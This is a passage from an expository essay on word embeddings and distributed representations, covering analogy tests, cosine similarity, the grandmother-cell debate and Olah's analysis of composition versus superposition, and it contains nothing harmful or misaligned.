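| Raw counts of neighbouring words | yes | no | yes |
| Rows learned by predicting text | yes | yes | yes |

The raw counts meet the 1986 condition if columns are treated as units, because each word has nonzero entries in many columns and most columns have nonzero entries for many words. But they aren't distributed by the 2010 definition, because the rows are long and mostly zero.

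Learned word vectors are usually both distributed and distributional, which helps explain why people confuse the terms. Bengio and colleagues tried without success to replace their learned vectors with compressed co-occurrence counts, but the two approaches later turned out to be more closely related than that failure suggests. The best-known methods for making word vectors are word2vec, which learns to predict which words occur near each other, and GloVe, which fits vectors to co-occurrence counts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains that the vectors from both methods can be written in terms of the top eigenvectors of a suitably scaled co-occurrence table, which capture the table's main patterns of variation.

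### The vector-offset method

Once a word's representation was a stored list of numbers, researchers could test it without running the network. The most famous test comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. Their network is recurrent, which means that it reads a text one word at a time and feeds its hidden layer's last activity back in along with the next word:

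s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V s(t))

Here w(t) is the one-hot code for the current word, s(t) the hidden layer's activity, f the sigmoid and g the softmax. U, W and V are grids of weights. The one-hot code again picks out one word's weights, here a column of U. Mikolov and colleagues write that "the word representations are found in the columns of U", and also that the hidden layer "maintains a representation of the sentence history". So they use "representation" to mean parameters for words and activity for sentence history, but they test only the columns.

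They noticed that pairs of words with the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. The vector for "apple" minus the vector for "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". To answer a question such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", they take the vector for "better", subtract "good", add "rough", and find the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

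Five invented vectors, all of length 1, are enough to try it.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| good | 1, 0 |
| better | 0.96, 0.28 |
| rough | 0.6, 0.8 |
| rougher | 0.28, 0.96 |
| smooth | −0.6, 0.8 |

The vector for better − good + rough is [0.56, 1.08]. Its cosine is 0.986 with "rough", 0.981 with "rougher" and 0.434 with "smooth", so the nearest word is "rough", which was already in the question. Researchers normally exclude the three question words, which leaves "rougher" as the nearest.

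To test the vectors, Mikolov and colleagues chose 100 common words of each of four types from newspaper text, paired each word with five others, and wrote 1,000 questions for each of eight relations. The relations are all grammatical, such as singular and plural or present and past, so the 8,000 questions do not include king − man + woman ≈ queen, the example that made the method famous.

| Vectors | Columns | Correct answers |
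|---|---|---|
| LSA | 80 | 12.8% |
| LSA | 320 | 16.5% |
| LSA | 640 | 11.3% |
| Recurrent network | 80 | 16.2% |
| Recurrent network | 320 | 28.5% |
| Recurrent network | 640 | 34.7% |
| Several recurrent networks combined | 1,600 | 39.6% |

Guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. The headline comparison of 39.6% with at most 16.5% is between a combination of several systems and a single LSA run with a fifth as many columns. With 640 columns each, the scores are still far apart, at 34.7% and 11.3%. With 80 columns each, the gap almost disappears, and LSA does better on nouns. The largest vectors scored 62.2% on the verb questions but only 23.9% on the adjective questions.

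They also tested the vectors on 69 relations of meaning, for which people had ranked word pairs from good to bad examples. The correlation between the people's rankings and those from the vectors was 0.275, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The best earlier system had reached 0.230. The correlation is modest, but the network had been trained only to predict words.

### Nearest neighbours instead of offsets

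The method can give the correct answer even when the space does not encode the relation as a constant offset. In the invented example, the step from "good" to "better" is [−0.04, 0.28] and the step from "rough" to "rougher" is [−0.32, 0.16], and these point about 55 degrees apart. The method still returns "rougher" because it is the closest remaining word to "rough". We get the same answer if we ignore "good" and "better" and take the nearest neighbour of "rough", or if we subtract the offset instead of adding it.

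Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran these checks on real word2vec vectors, using a different set of about 19,500 questions in 14 categories, including capitals and currencies as well as grammar. When he allowed the question's own words as answers, the nearest word was the third word of the question ("rough" in the example) 93% of the time and the second word 5% of the time. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of analogy research, notes the same tendency in other offset methods.

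With the question words excluded as possible answers, the method scored 60% on average. Simply choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word scored 24%, so a good part of the method's success doesn't require the offset. For plurals, this baseline scored 70%, and applying the offset in the opposite direction scored 45%. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that a noun and its plural have similar vectors.

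Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy fell by 11 points on average, even though going from "better" to "good" uses the same offset as going from "good" to "better", with the sign changed. For American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, which is understandable because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and their countries, which pair one to one.

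The offset still contributes something, since the full method beat the baselines in every category. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so more of the full method's accuracy there comes from the offset. Linzen's comparison of three sets of vectors shows why the raw score can mislead. The set trained on the narrowest contexts scored lowest, at 53%, but had the largest lead over the baselines, so it provides the best evidence for consistent offsets.

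A better test would measure the offsets directly, and *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) proposes two scores for this. The first measures how nearly parallel the offsets of a whole set of word pairs are. A space could do well on this score by separating countries from capitals without encoding which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing will be roughly parallel to the offset from China to Paris. The second score therefore measures whether the offsets of correctly matched pairs are more alike than those of unrelated pairs.

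### The same regularities in sparse vectors

Even where the offsets are real, they may have little to do with dense vectors or neural networks. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) compared word2vec vectors of 600 numbers with much longer vectors made by counting. Each entry in a long vector corresponds to one context, such as the word "majesty" immediately before the target word. Its value is the logarithm of how many times more often the word and context occur together than they would by chance, with negative values set to 0. Each long vector has roughly 760,000 entries, about four times the number of words, but only about 400 are nonzero for a typical word.

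They first rewrote the offset method. If all vectors have length 1, looking for the word closest to better − good + rough gives the same ranking as scoring each candidate d by

cos(d, rough) − cos(d, good) + cos(d, better)

For "rougher" this is 0.936 − 0.280 + 0.538, or 1.194, and for "smooth" it is 0.528. The method therefore looks for a word that is similar to two of the question words and unlike the third, which helps explain its errors. For the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", it returned "Mosul" instead of "Iraq" with both kinds of vector. "Mosul" is so similar to "Baghdad" that this one term in the sum outweighs the similarity between "Iraq" and "England" as countries.

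Levy and Goldberg addressed this by multiplying the two similarities they wanted to be high and dividing by the third, which makes it harder for any single term to dominate. The results on the 8,000 questions from 2013 and on the larger set that Linzen later used were as follows.

| Method | Vectors | 8,000 questions | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding similarities | word2vec | 54.0% | 62.7% |
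| Adding similarities | Sparse counts | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| Multiplying similarities | word2vec | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Multiplying similarities | Sparse counts | 56.8% | 68.2% |

The dense vectors score far higher than the count vectors when the test adds the similarities, but about the same when it multiplies them, so the earlier gap came largely from how the test combined the similarities. Levy and Goldberg conclude that training is "not discovering novel patterns" but preserving ones already present in the counts. The two kinds of vector sometimes succeed on different questions, though. Both were right on 44% of the 8,000 questions, only word2vec on 15%, and only the count vectors on 13%.

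They also tried a stricter method that uses only the direction of the offset and ignores how far the answer is from the question words. Accuracy on the 8,000 questions fell to 9.3% for word2vec and 0.7% for the counts. Given "man is to woman as king is to what?", this method may return a feminine word that has nothing to do with royalty. It did better than the ordinary method when the task was only to rank given pairs of related words. This suggests that offset directions carry some information about relations, but too little to pick one word out of a vocabulary.

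Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose an explanation for why text contains such regularities. In their model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently raises or lowers the chance of two words occurring together. The combined effect is a product with one factor for each attribute, so its logarithm is a sum. Each word vector built from the main patterns in the table of these logarithms is also a sum, of a fixed vector plus or minus one vector for each attribute. King and queen then differ only in the gender part, as do man and woman, so the two offsets are equal.

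Real words don't have such tidy attributes, but the result holds approximately when the model includes noise or leaves out most of the possible words. It also explains why the analogy still works after every co-occurrence of pairs like king and queen is removed from the data, since the relation depends on how each word occurs with all the others. For the same reason, success on analogies is weak evidence that a vector is distributed in either sense, and better evidence that it is distributional.

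### What cosine similarity measures

Both the analogy test and everyday comparisons of words rely on cosine similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary. They study simple linear models that recommend items to users. Each model gives every user and item a vector, then predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching entries of their two vectors and adding up the products.

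Suppose a user has the vector [3, 5] and two films have the vectors [2, 1] and [2, −1]. The predicted interest is 11 for the first film and 1 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0.6. Halving the first number in both film vectors and doubling the first number in the user's vector doesn't change the predictions, but the films are now [1, 1] and [1, −1], and their cosine is 0. If we instead double the films' original first number and halve the user's, the cosine is 0.88. The model makes the same predictions in all three cases, so we can't tell from its behaviour which cosine is right.

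Whether training leaves this freedom depends on how it discourages large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two common methods. The first penalises only the product of the two sets of vectors, which rescaling doesn't change. In an extreme case, one permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. The second penalises each set separately, which fixes the scale. The axes can still be rotated, but this doesn't affect cosines, so they are unique, though not necessarily good measures of similarity in meaning.

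The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar trouble in deep networks but do not demonstrate it. In principle, the network from 2003 allows the same rescaling. C affects the output only through the products Hx and Wx, so doubling a column of C while halving the matching weights would change no prediction. In practice, Bengio and colleagues penalised large values in C and the other weights, so rescaling would change the training objective even though the predictions stayed the same. But in the recurrent network from 2013, each number in a word's column goes directly into a sigmoid together with input from the previous words, so the same rescaling would change the output. The argument therefore doesn't by itself invalidate the scores on the 8,000 questions.

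Bouhsine replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) that the problem is comparing vectors by angle when they were not trained for that comparison. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling a column is normally ruled out because it would change some of the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the vectors' directions. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training with cosine similarity, so the disagreement is mostly about how general the warning should be.

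Cosine can also depend on things other than meaning, such as word frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) finds that the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning falls by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubles. A word a thousand times as common as another would score about 0.1 lower, even though the meanings match equally well.

Another problem arises when a few columns vary much more than the rest. The vectors [100, 1] and [100, −1] have opposite second numbers, yet their cosine is 0.9998. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how much this matters in 19 current models that turn whole sentences into vectors. The study compared 19 similarity measures on seven sets of sentence pairs, scoring each by its correlation with human labels. In ten models, whose variation is well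 spread over the columns, the best alternative scored only 0.001 higher than cosine. In the other nine, where single columns dominate, it scored 0.055 higher. The measures that did better than cosine, such as comparing the rank order of the entries, keep a few large numbers from dominating the result.

The models trained to make cosine meaningful mostly fell into the first group, which supports Bouhsine's position. However, E5-Mistral has dominant columns despite such training, and multilingual BERT has none even though it lacked that training. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine regained most of its lost performance. Cosine is therefore a reasonable choice for most models that people use to search or compare texts, and the share of variation in the largest column gives a quick check of whether it suits a particular model.

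### Analogies in current language models

Researchers testing large language models have to specify which vectors they use. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models 846 analogy questions that people had answered in an earlier study, and asked 390 people to rate the answers. They then tested how well different vectors predicted the ratings by measuring, for each rated analogy, whether the offset between the first two words was parallel to the offset between the last two.

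Parallel offsets in the older GloVe vectors predicted the ratings best, with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. For hidden states from four of the language models, recorded while the model read each word alone, the coefficients were between 0.033 and 0.094. Hidden states recorded while the model read the whole analogy predicted the ratings even less well. So language models can produce answers that fit the parallelogram in GloVe even when their own activity shows little sign of the same parallelogram.

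The study also partly supports Linzen's criticism. Simple similarity to the third word again predicted the answers people and models gave better overall than parallel offsets did. But parallel offsets, unlike similarity, explained which answers people rated highly. The offsets seem to capture part of what makes an analogy good, even though answering the question doesn't require using them.

Hidden states may encode relations between words even when the offsets in the raw states are weak, because each state also holds the word's spelling and other information that affects the cosine. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested Llama-2-7b, a language model from 2023. On raw hidden states, sums such as Athens − Greece + China gave the right nearest neighbour 47% of the time. When they transformed the states with weights from attention heads (parts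 of the attention block) that copy word meanings from one place in a text to another, accuracy rose to 80%. The raw score therefore underestimates what the hidden state contains, at least in this model. Heads that copy literal words gave a different transformation, suited to sums such as coding − code + dance.

### One stored vector, many hidden states

One of the 8,000 questions from 2013 starts with "see is to saw". "Saw" also names a tool, but the recurrent network has only one column for the word, so training on either use changes that column. Ten years earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that words with several meanings were "probably not well served" by a single point, and they planned to give each such word several points.

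The network's equations already allowed another solution, which was to represent a word by the hidden state it produces in context. Suppose there are two hidden units and the column for "saw" is [1, −1]. If "saw" is the first word and the hidden state starts at zero, the column is the only thing in the sum, and the sigmoid gives activities of 0.73 and 0.27. As in Hinton's network, these are the stored numbers after squashing. If the network has already read "she", and this adds [1, 0] to the sum, the totals are 2 and −1 and the hidden state is [0.88, 0.27]. If it has read "a rusty" instead, and this adds [−1, 2], the totals are 0 and 1 and the hidden state is [0.50, 0.73]. The column is [1, −1] in every case, so anyone who takes it as the representation of "saw" will conclude that the network doesn't separate the verb from the tool, even though the hidden states show that it can.

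A hidden state can depend on context without identifying which meaning a word has. The recurrent network has exactly the same hidden state after the first word of "Saw blades rust" and "Saw Mary yesterday", because it hasn't read any further. The next word shows which meaning of "saw" is intended, but reading it also updates the hidden state to include that word. Mikolov and colleagues were right to describe the hidden state as representing the history of the sentence, since it reflects everything read so far and not "saw" in particular.

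Transformers changed this by keeping a separate hidden state for each position in the text, so the state for "saw" remains available as the model processes later words. In models that read from left to right, the vector for "Saw" at the start of a text still can't reflect the words that follow. Models such as BERT use the words on both sides, so their vectors can distinguish the tool from the verb even in that position.

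The word "embedding" now often means a pattern of activity with no stored counterpart. In Parupudi's comparison, the "text embedding" from a plain language model is either the average of the vectors at all positions in a sentence or the vector at the last position.

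## What exactly makes a representation distributed?

By the 1986 definition, a representation is distributed if each item uses many units and each unit serves many items, whether the vector comes from a table or from a running network. ASCII, a standard code for English characters, meets this definition because each letter uses several bits and each bit serves many letters. For example, C is 1000011 and G is 1000111. Few people would call a text file a distributed representation, so either the definition is too loose or distributed representations are more ordinary than the term suggests.

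### Extended, coarse or superposed

In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for what the standard examples of distributed representation have in common. He considered extension, coarse coding and superposition, according to the summary in *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a LibreTexts textbook section by the cognitive scientist Michael Dawson.

A representation is extended if it uses many units for each item, which helps it survive damage. The earlier example of a hundred units for "dog" is extended, even though no other word uses any of those units.

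Coarse coding, as with the dot on a square, also requires the units to respond to wide, overlapping ranges of similar items. The hundred private units for "dog" don't meet this requirement. Neither does any code whose units respond to unrelated items, though connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, count many such codes as distributed.

Van Gelder settled on superposition, which means that different contents use the same resources. He thought this was strict enough to exclude many kinds of representation and broad enough to cover nearly all the standard examples. The clearest cases are in the weights. Suppose an output unit has two inputs and should give 4 for the input [1, 1] and 2 for the input [1, −1]. Weights of [2, 2] produce the 4, and weights of [1, −1] produce the 2. Adding them gives [3, 1], which produces both answers, so each weight now holds part of both facts.

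Van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), gives a strict version of the idea, in which a single point in the space of representations stands for many contents at once. The pair of weights [3, 1] is such a point. The strict version excludes text files, because seven bits such as the ASCII pattern for C hold only one letter at a time. But it also seems to exclude the six activities for Colin in Hinton's network, which stand for one person at a time. The 1991 paper also counts a representation as distributed when different items are patterns of activity over the same units. This includes the activities for Colin, but it seems to include text files as well.

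Superposition also comes in degrees. The two weights above can store two such facts, but adding a third would usually corrupt the first two. Dawson gives the example of a Hopfield network, a memory network that settles into stored patterns and can hold only about 18 of them for every 100 units.

Dawson's main objection is that none of the three properties separates connectionist theories from classical ones, which explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Mental images, a classical idea, are extended over space. Venn diagrams are a form of coarse coding, since each circle locates something roughly and the overlap locates it more precisely. A classical theory can also use superposition, for example by representing "robin" and "sparrow" as lists of features that both include "has wings".

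The objection works against the loose version of superposition, but I think van Gelder could fairly reply that it doesn't work against the strict one.

The list for "robin" stands only for robins, even though it shares an entry with another list. The thesis therefore concludes that distributed schemes are incompatible with symbolic ones as cognitive scientists usually define them.

Van Gelder later became less sure of the whole approach. In his encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, he still lists superposition in the weights, but he warns that defining distribution by how items correspond to resources "may be misguided", because the essence of distribution might be some other property.

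### Letters and words

Whether units count as shared depends on the chosen set of items, as the coloured shapes and the family trees showed. This became important in a dispute about grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each stand for one familiar person or thing. The name comes from a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969, about a fictional surgeon who removed, cell by cell, a patient's memory of his mother, then moved on to grandmothers (Barwich, 2019, *The Value of Failure in Science*).

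In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that the very selective responses of some real neurons support localist theories, which give each familiar word, face or object its own unit. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that Bowers had not specified the set of items. Their example is the interactive activation model, a network for reading four-letter words. It has one layer of units for letters in particular positions and a layer above it with one unit per word. Here are the letter units for three words, where T1 means a T in first position.

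| Word | T1 | L1 | I2 | L3 | M3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tile | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| lime | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether the letter layer is local or distributed depends on what we take it to represent. It is local for letters in their positions, because T1 is active only for an initial T. It is distributed for words, because "time" activates four units, each of which is also active for another word. If we instead consider the letter L regardless of position, the layer has two units for it.

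Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2011), in *Neural representations of compositional structures*, found the same dependence in a simulation of spiking neurons. When they presented only basic shapes, one neuron fired only for "triangle", so it looked like a local "triangle cell". When they presented general categories, it also fired for "colour", and when they presented coloured shapes, it fired for many of them at different rates.

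### What a unit responds to and what it codes for

Bowers had anticipated part of this. He argued that a localist unit may respond to several things and still code for only one. In the reading model, the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue", because the two words share letters. The weaker response doesn't make the "blue" unit a representation of "blur".

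Plaut and McClelland complain that Bowers never defined "codes for". They suggest that he meant where knowledge is located, which in a neural network is in the connections rather than the activity. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of one unit. Removing that unit would stop the model from recognizing "time" as a word, but not "tile" or "lime". The knowledge of words is therefore local even though each word produces a distributed pattern in the letter layer, so distributed activity is weak evidence of distributed knowledge.

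Selective activity is also weak evidence that knowledge is stored locally, because a neuron that fires only for circles may not be needed to represent them. Stewart and colleagues used 5,000 simulated neurons to represent a vector of 100 numbers, such as the one for "circle", and then destroyed neurons, starting with those most specific to that vector. They could destroy about half before accuracy fell much.

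This distinction helps clarify van Gelder's definition. The facts superposed in the weights [3, 1] are distributed knowledge, while the 1986 definition concerns activity. A network can have either without the other, so simply calling it "distributed" may hide a disagreement about whether to look at its weights or its activity.

Plaut and McClelland also object to how Bowers divided up distributed codes. He called a code dense if many units are active and each responds to unrelated things, coarse if many are active and each responds to similar things, and sparse if few are active and each responds to unrelated things. They replace these categories with two measurements, sparsity and perplexity. Sparsity is the fraction of units that an item activates. Perplexity is the degree to which a unit responds to unrelated things, and is different from the perplexity used to score language models. A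 code can be sparse and still have high perplexity. In the rat hippocampus, for example, one neuron can respond to completely different places in two very similar environments.

On their account, training determines where a network falls on both scales. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs tend to produce denser activity, which helps generalisation. Activity tends to be sparser, which limits interference, when similar inputs may need quite different outputs, as in recognising words and faces. Bowers had treated dense codes as a core claim of their theory, but they deny that the theory takes any position on how dense a code should be.

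*Measuring sparseness in the brain* (Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, 2010) proposes placing local, distributed and grandmother-cell codes on a single continuum of sparseness. This is convenient for recordings, but it leaves out whether the things a neuron responds to are related. It also doesn't distinguish a hundred units used only for "dog" from a hundred that are also used for other concepts.

### Fifty to 150 objects per neuron

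The best-known number in the dispute comes from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006). The medial temporal lobe includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Some of its neurons respond to different pictures of one celebrity and to none of about a hundred other pictures. A hundred pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognise, so such a neuron may not be a grandmother cell, even though it looks like one.

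The researchers therefore estimated *a*, the fraction of all stimuli that a typical neuron responds to. They used 1,425 recorded signals, each treated as one neuron, from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Sessions used 88 pictures on average. They counted a neuron as responding if it fired at least twice in a set period after the picture appeared and its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its usual level.

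If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, and a neuron responds to s of S pictures, then the probability of each value of a is proportional to

a^s · (1 − a)^(S−s)

For a neuron that responds to none of 100 pictures, this gives an average estimate of 1/102, or about 1%, even if the true figure is far lower. Many silent neurons are better evidence of a low figure than one, so Waydo and colleagues analysed all the neurons in a session jointly. Their estimate averaged 0.54% across sessions. An adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, according to an older estimate. Multiplying that range by 0.54% gives 54 to 162 objects per neuron, which they round to 50 to 150. The region has about a billion neurons, so each object would activate some five million of them.

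With a threshold of three standard deviations, the estimate of a rises to 1.2%, and the same multiplication gives 120 to 360 objects. But Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper bound, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session and because the pictures showed things the patients knew well, which may evoke more responses.

They also assumed that all the neurons have the same a. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that this assumption fits later data from the same region extremely badly. For the hippocampus, a good fit needed two groups, with about 7% of the neurons each responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% each responding to 0.1%. Assuming the same range for the number of recognisable objects, a neuron in the small group would respond to 260 to 780 objects, and one in the large group to 10 to 30. The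 small group would also make up about two-fifths of the neurons that respond to at least one of 100 pictures, so the neurons that researchers notice are not typical.

A code with 10 objects per neuron is still not local, but it is much closer to local than one with 150. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland answer that if each neuron responds to 0.2% of stimuli and these all show one thing, there can be at most 500 things to represent, which is far too few for everything a person recognises. Their answer depends on the neurons being part of a system for recognising objects. Waydo and colleagues mention another possibility, that the neurons signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case the system might be tracking only a few hundred items, and a neuron might respond to just one or a few of them.

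### Tulips and toast

Plaut and McClelland's deeper objection is that it's unclear what counts as the "one thing" a unit represents. A tulip on McClelland's dining table, or the toast Bowers ate on a particular morning, can't have had a dedicated neuron before anyone had seen it. A localist can give one unit to toast in general, but that unit would respond the same way to white and brown toast, which people can tell apart. Adding units for subtypes doesn't solve the problem, since some further distinction will always matter to somebody. If every remembered slice has its own unit, recognising a new slice draws on many of those units, so the knowledge is no longer local.

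In a reply he quotes in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers says that the theory concerns only familiar categories. McClelland needs a unit for that particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough for recognition, and the vivid detail of each flower may come from activity at other levels of the visual system.

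This is a good answer to the claim that the brain would need too many neurons. It also answers some of the experimental evidence against grandmother cells. In 2017, Chang and Tsao reported that neurons in monkeys encode human faces jointly, along the dimensions of a "face space", and concluded that single cells don't encode individual faces. Bowers points out that the monkeys didn't know the people, so no localist would have expected a cell for each of them. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* makes the same criticism of this line of evidence more generally.

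The reply is less effective for the toast example. If patterns across other neurons distinguish one slice from another, the code is local for toast as a class and distributed for particular slices. This is compatible with Plaut and McClelland's point about sets of entities, although they would doubt that the brain has a single toast unit.

In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, Bowers (2017) also reports that artificial networks trained to recall one item at a time learned distributed codes, while similar networks trained to recall sequences learned local ones. The likely reason is that distributed patterns can become ambiguous when they are combined. In the dense binary code from earlier, "dog" is [1, 1, 0], "hot" is [1, 0, 1] and "guard" is [0, 1, 1]. Any two of these words together switch on all three units, so the activity doesn't show which two are present.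 A code with one unit per word avoids this ambiguity. The finding is evidence against the view that trained networks always use distributed codes, but it is consistent with Plaut and McClelland's expectation that the type of code depends on the task.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to describe codes between the local and distributed extremes. Olah reanalysed these codes in the informal note of 2023 and concluded that they don't lie on one scale. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen objects. Each unit is either on or off, and the patterns below are invented.

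| Code | Units | Active for a red circle | Active for a green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16, one per object | "red circle" | "green square" |
| Semi-local | 8, one per colour and one per shape | "red", "circle" | "green", "square" |
| Semi-distributed | 6, A–C for colour and D–F for shape | A, C, D, F | A, B, D, E |
| Dense | 4, shared by all objects | none | first and third |

In the semi-distributed code, blue is B and C, and black is the absence of any colour unit. Triangle is E and F, and star is the absence of any shape unit. The dense code uses all sixteen patterns that four units can make:

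| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0000 | 1111 | 0011 | 1100 |
| Green | 0101 | 1010 | 1110 | 0001 |
| Blue | 0110 | 1001 | 1101 | 0010 |
| Black | 1011 | 0100 | 1000 | 0111 |

All four codes distinguish every object, but they differ in what the next layer can easily use. A linear reader is a unit that turns on when the weighted sum of the activities exceeds a threshold. The table shows what such a unit can select when one object is present.

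| Code | Any single object | Any colour or shape | Any set of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | yes | yes | yes |
| Semi-local | yes | yes | no |
| Semi-distributed | yes | yes | no |
| Dense | yes | no | no |

In the semi-local code, red has its own unit. In the semi-distributed code, a reader can find green by adding A and B, because only green activates both. Neither code lets a linear reader select red circles and blue squares while rejecting red squares and blue circles, because both pairs use the same colours and the same shapes. The two dots in the 1986 chapter pose the same problem. The local code lets a linear reader select any set by giving positive weights to the units for that set.

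A reader can't detect even "red" from the dense code. It would have to turn on for both 0000 and 1111, whose totals add up to the sum of all four weights. The totals for the green circle, 0101, and the green square, 1010, add up to the same sum, so if both red totals exceed the threshold, at least one green total must too. Similar arguments rule out every other colour and shape in this table. A network would need another nonlinear layer to extract them.

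A property can be easy to read from a code without being one of the parts the code is built from. In the local code, for example, a linear readout can detect red by adding up the four units for red objects. Olah still doubts that we should say this code has a feature for red, since each unit stands for a whole object.

### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah calls the strategy of the semi-local code composition. It represents an object by combining separate features, and each feature has the same meaning in every combination. The dense code uses superposition, by which Olah means storing more features than there are units. The semi-distributed code uses some of each, with composed colours and shapes but fewer units than features. (Olah sets aside codes that become local if we merely rotate the axes.)

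Olah uses "superposition" more narrowly than van Gelder does. The "red" unit in the semi-local code helps represent four objects, which is the kind of sharing Dawson had in mind with "has wings". For Olah, that unit represents only red, and the code contains no superposition. In his terms, Dawson's classical feature lists are therefore examples of composition.

The two strategies compete because a fixed number of units can form only so many patterns, and a pattern used for a new combination of old features can't also represent an unrelated item. Ten on-off units can form 2^10, or 1,024, patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so ten units can represent at most ten such features. If only one item can be present at a time, each item needs only one pattern, so ten units can represent 1,024 items.

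Between the extremes, a network can represent more features with the same units when some combinations of features never occur. If at most two features occur together, n features need 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 patterns, and ten units have enough patterns for 44 features. This count shows only that each combination can have a different pattern, not that a linear reader could separate the features. But it explains why Olah expects superposition when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs.

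The semi-distributed code involves the same trade-off on a small scale. It can represent four colours with three units because each object has only one colour. Red and green together activate A, B and C, but so do red and blue, so the code can't distinguish these mixtures. The semi-local code uses one more unit for colour and can represent any mixture.

The strategies also generalise differently. When a network with the semi-local code learns something about red triangles, some of the change affects the weight from "red", so it carries over to red stars. In the dense code, the red triangle is 0011 and the red star is 1100, so they share no active units and nothing carries over. The learning does carry over to the black star, 0111, which is neither red nor a triangle. Of the two benefits often credited to distributed representations, useful generalisation comes mainly from composition, and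 holding more items than there are units comes mainly from superposition.

### What a dense embedding vector satisfies

A table of random decimals, with 100,000 rows for words and 300 columns, is distributed by the definition that Turian and colleagues gave in 2010, because its rows are dense, low-dimensional and real-valued. Each row is also extended, because it uses all 300 columns. If we treat columns as units, the table meets the 1986 definition too, since every column helps represent every word. Treating columns as units is fair because a word's row becomes activity when the network looks up the word.

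The random table doesn't satisfy the definitions that concern what the numbers stand for. Its columns don't respond to ranges of similar words, so it has no coarse coding. Its vector for "queen" isn't made of parts that also appear in "king" and "woman", so it has no composition. A trained table may have both, but showing this requires evidence other than density, such as the parallel offsets in word analogies, which Olah gives as the classic example of composition. Having more words than columns doesn't prove superposition in Olah's sense, because 100,000 words could be combinations of fewer than 300 features.

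Most embedding vectors also fail the strict version of van Gelder's definition. The row for "dog" represents one word, whereas the weights [3, 1] held two facts at once. The row for a word like "saw" is a partial exception because it represents both the verb and the tool.

An embedding table looks surprisingly local in where it stores knowledge. Although deleting a column changes every word a little, deleting the row for "dog" removes what the table holds about "dog" and leaves the other 99,999 rows intact, much as removing one unit from the reading model removed only "time". In this respect the table resembles conventional computer memory, with one address per item, which Hinton and colleagues contrasted with their own.

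## Do the individual units matter, or only the space they span?

In an ordinary embedding table, a word's vector has nonzero values in nearly every column, but the number of nonzero values depends on the axes we choose. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distances or angles between vectors. So "spread over many units" describes the network, rather than just our choice of coordinates, only if the network does something to its units one at a time.

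### Rotating "dog" and "cat"

Suppose a layer of two units represents "dog" as [1, 1] and "cat" as [1, −1]. Both units help represent both words, so the code is distributed in the 1986 sense, as far as two units allow.

We can describe the same vectors with new axes. One new coordinate is the sum of the two old numbers divided by √2, and the other is their difference divided by √2. (This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them.) "Dog" becomes [√2, 0] and "cat" becomes [0, √2]. Each word now has an axis to itself, so the code is local. Both vectors still have length √2, they still meet at a right angle, and the distance between them is still 2. An orthogonal change of axes is one that preserves all lengths and angles, as this one does. Olah calls this kind of distribution trivial because a local code can be turned into a distributed one just by changing the axes this way.

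It stops being trivial once a ReLU comes next, replacing every negative number with 0.

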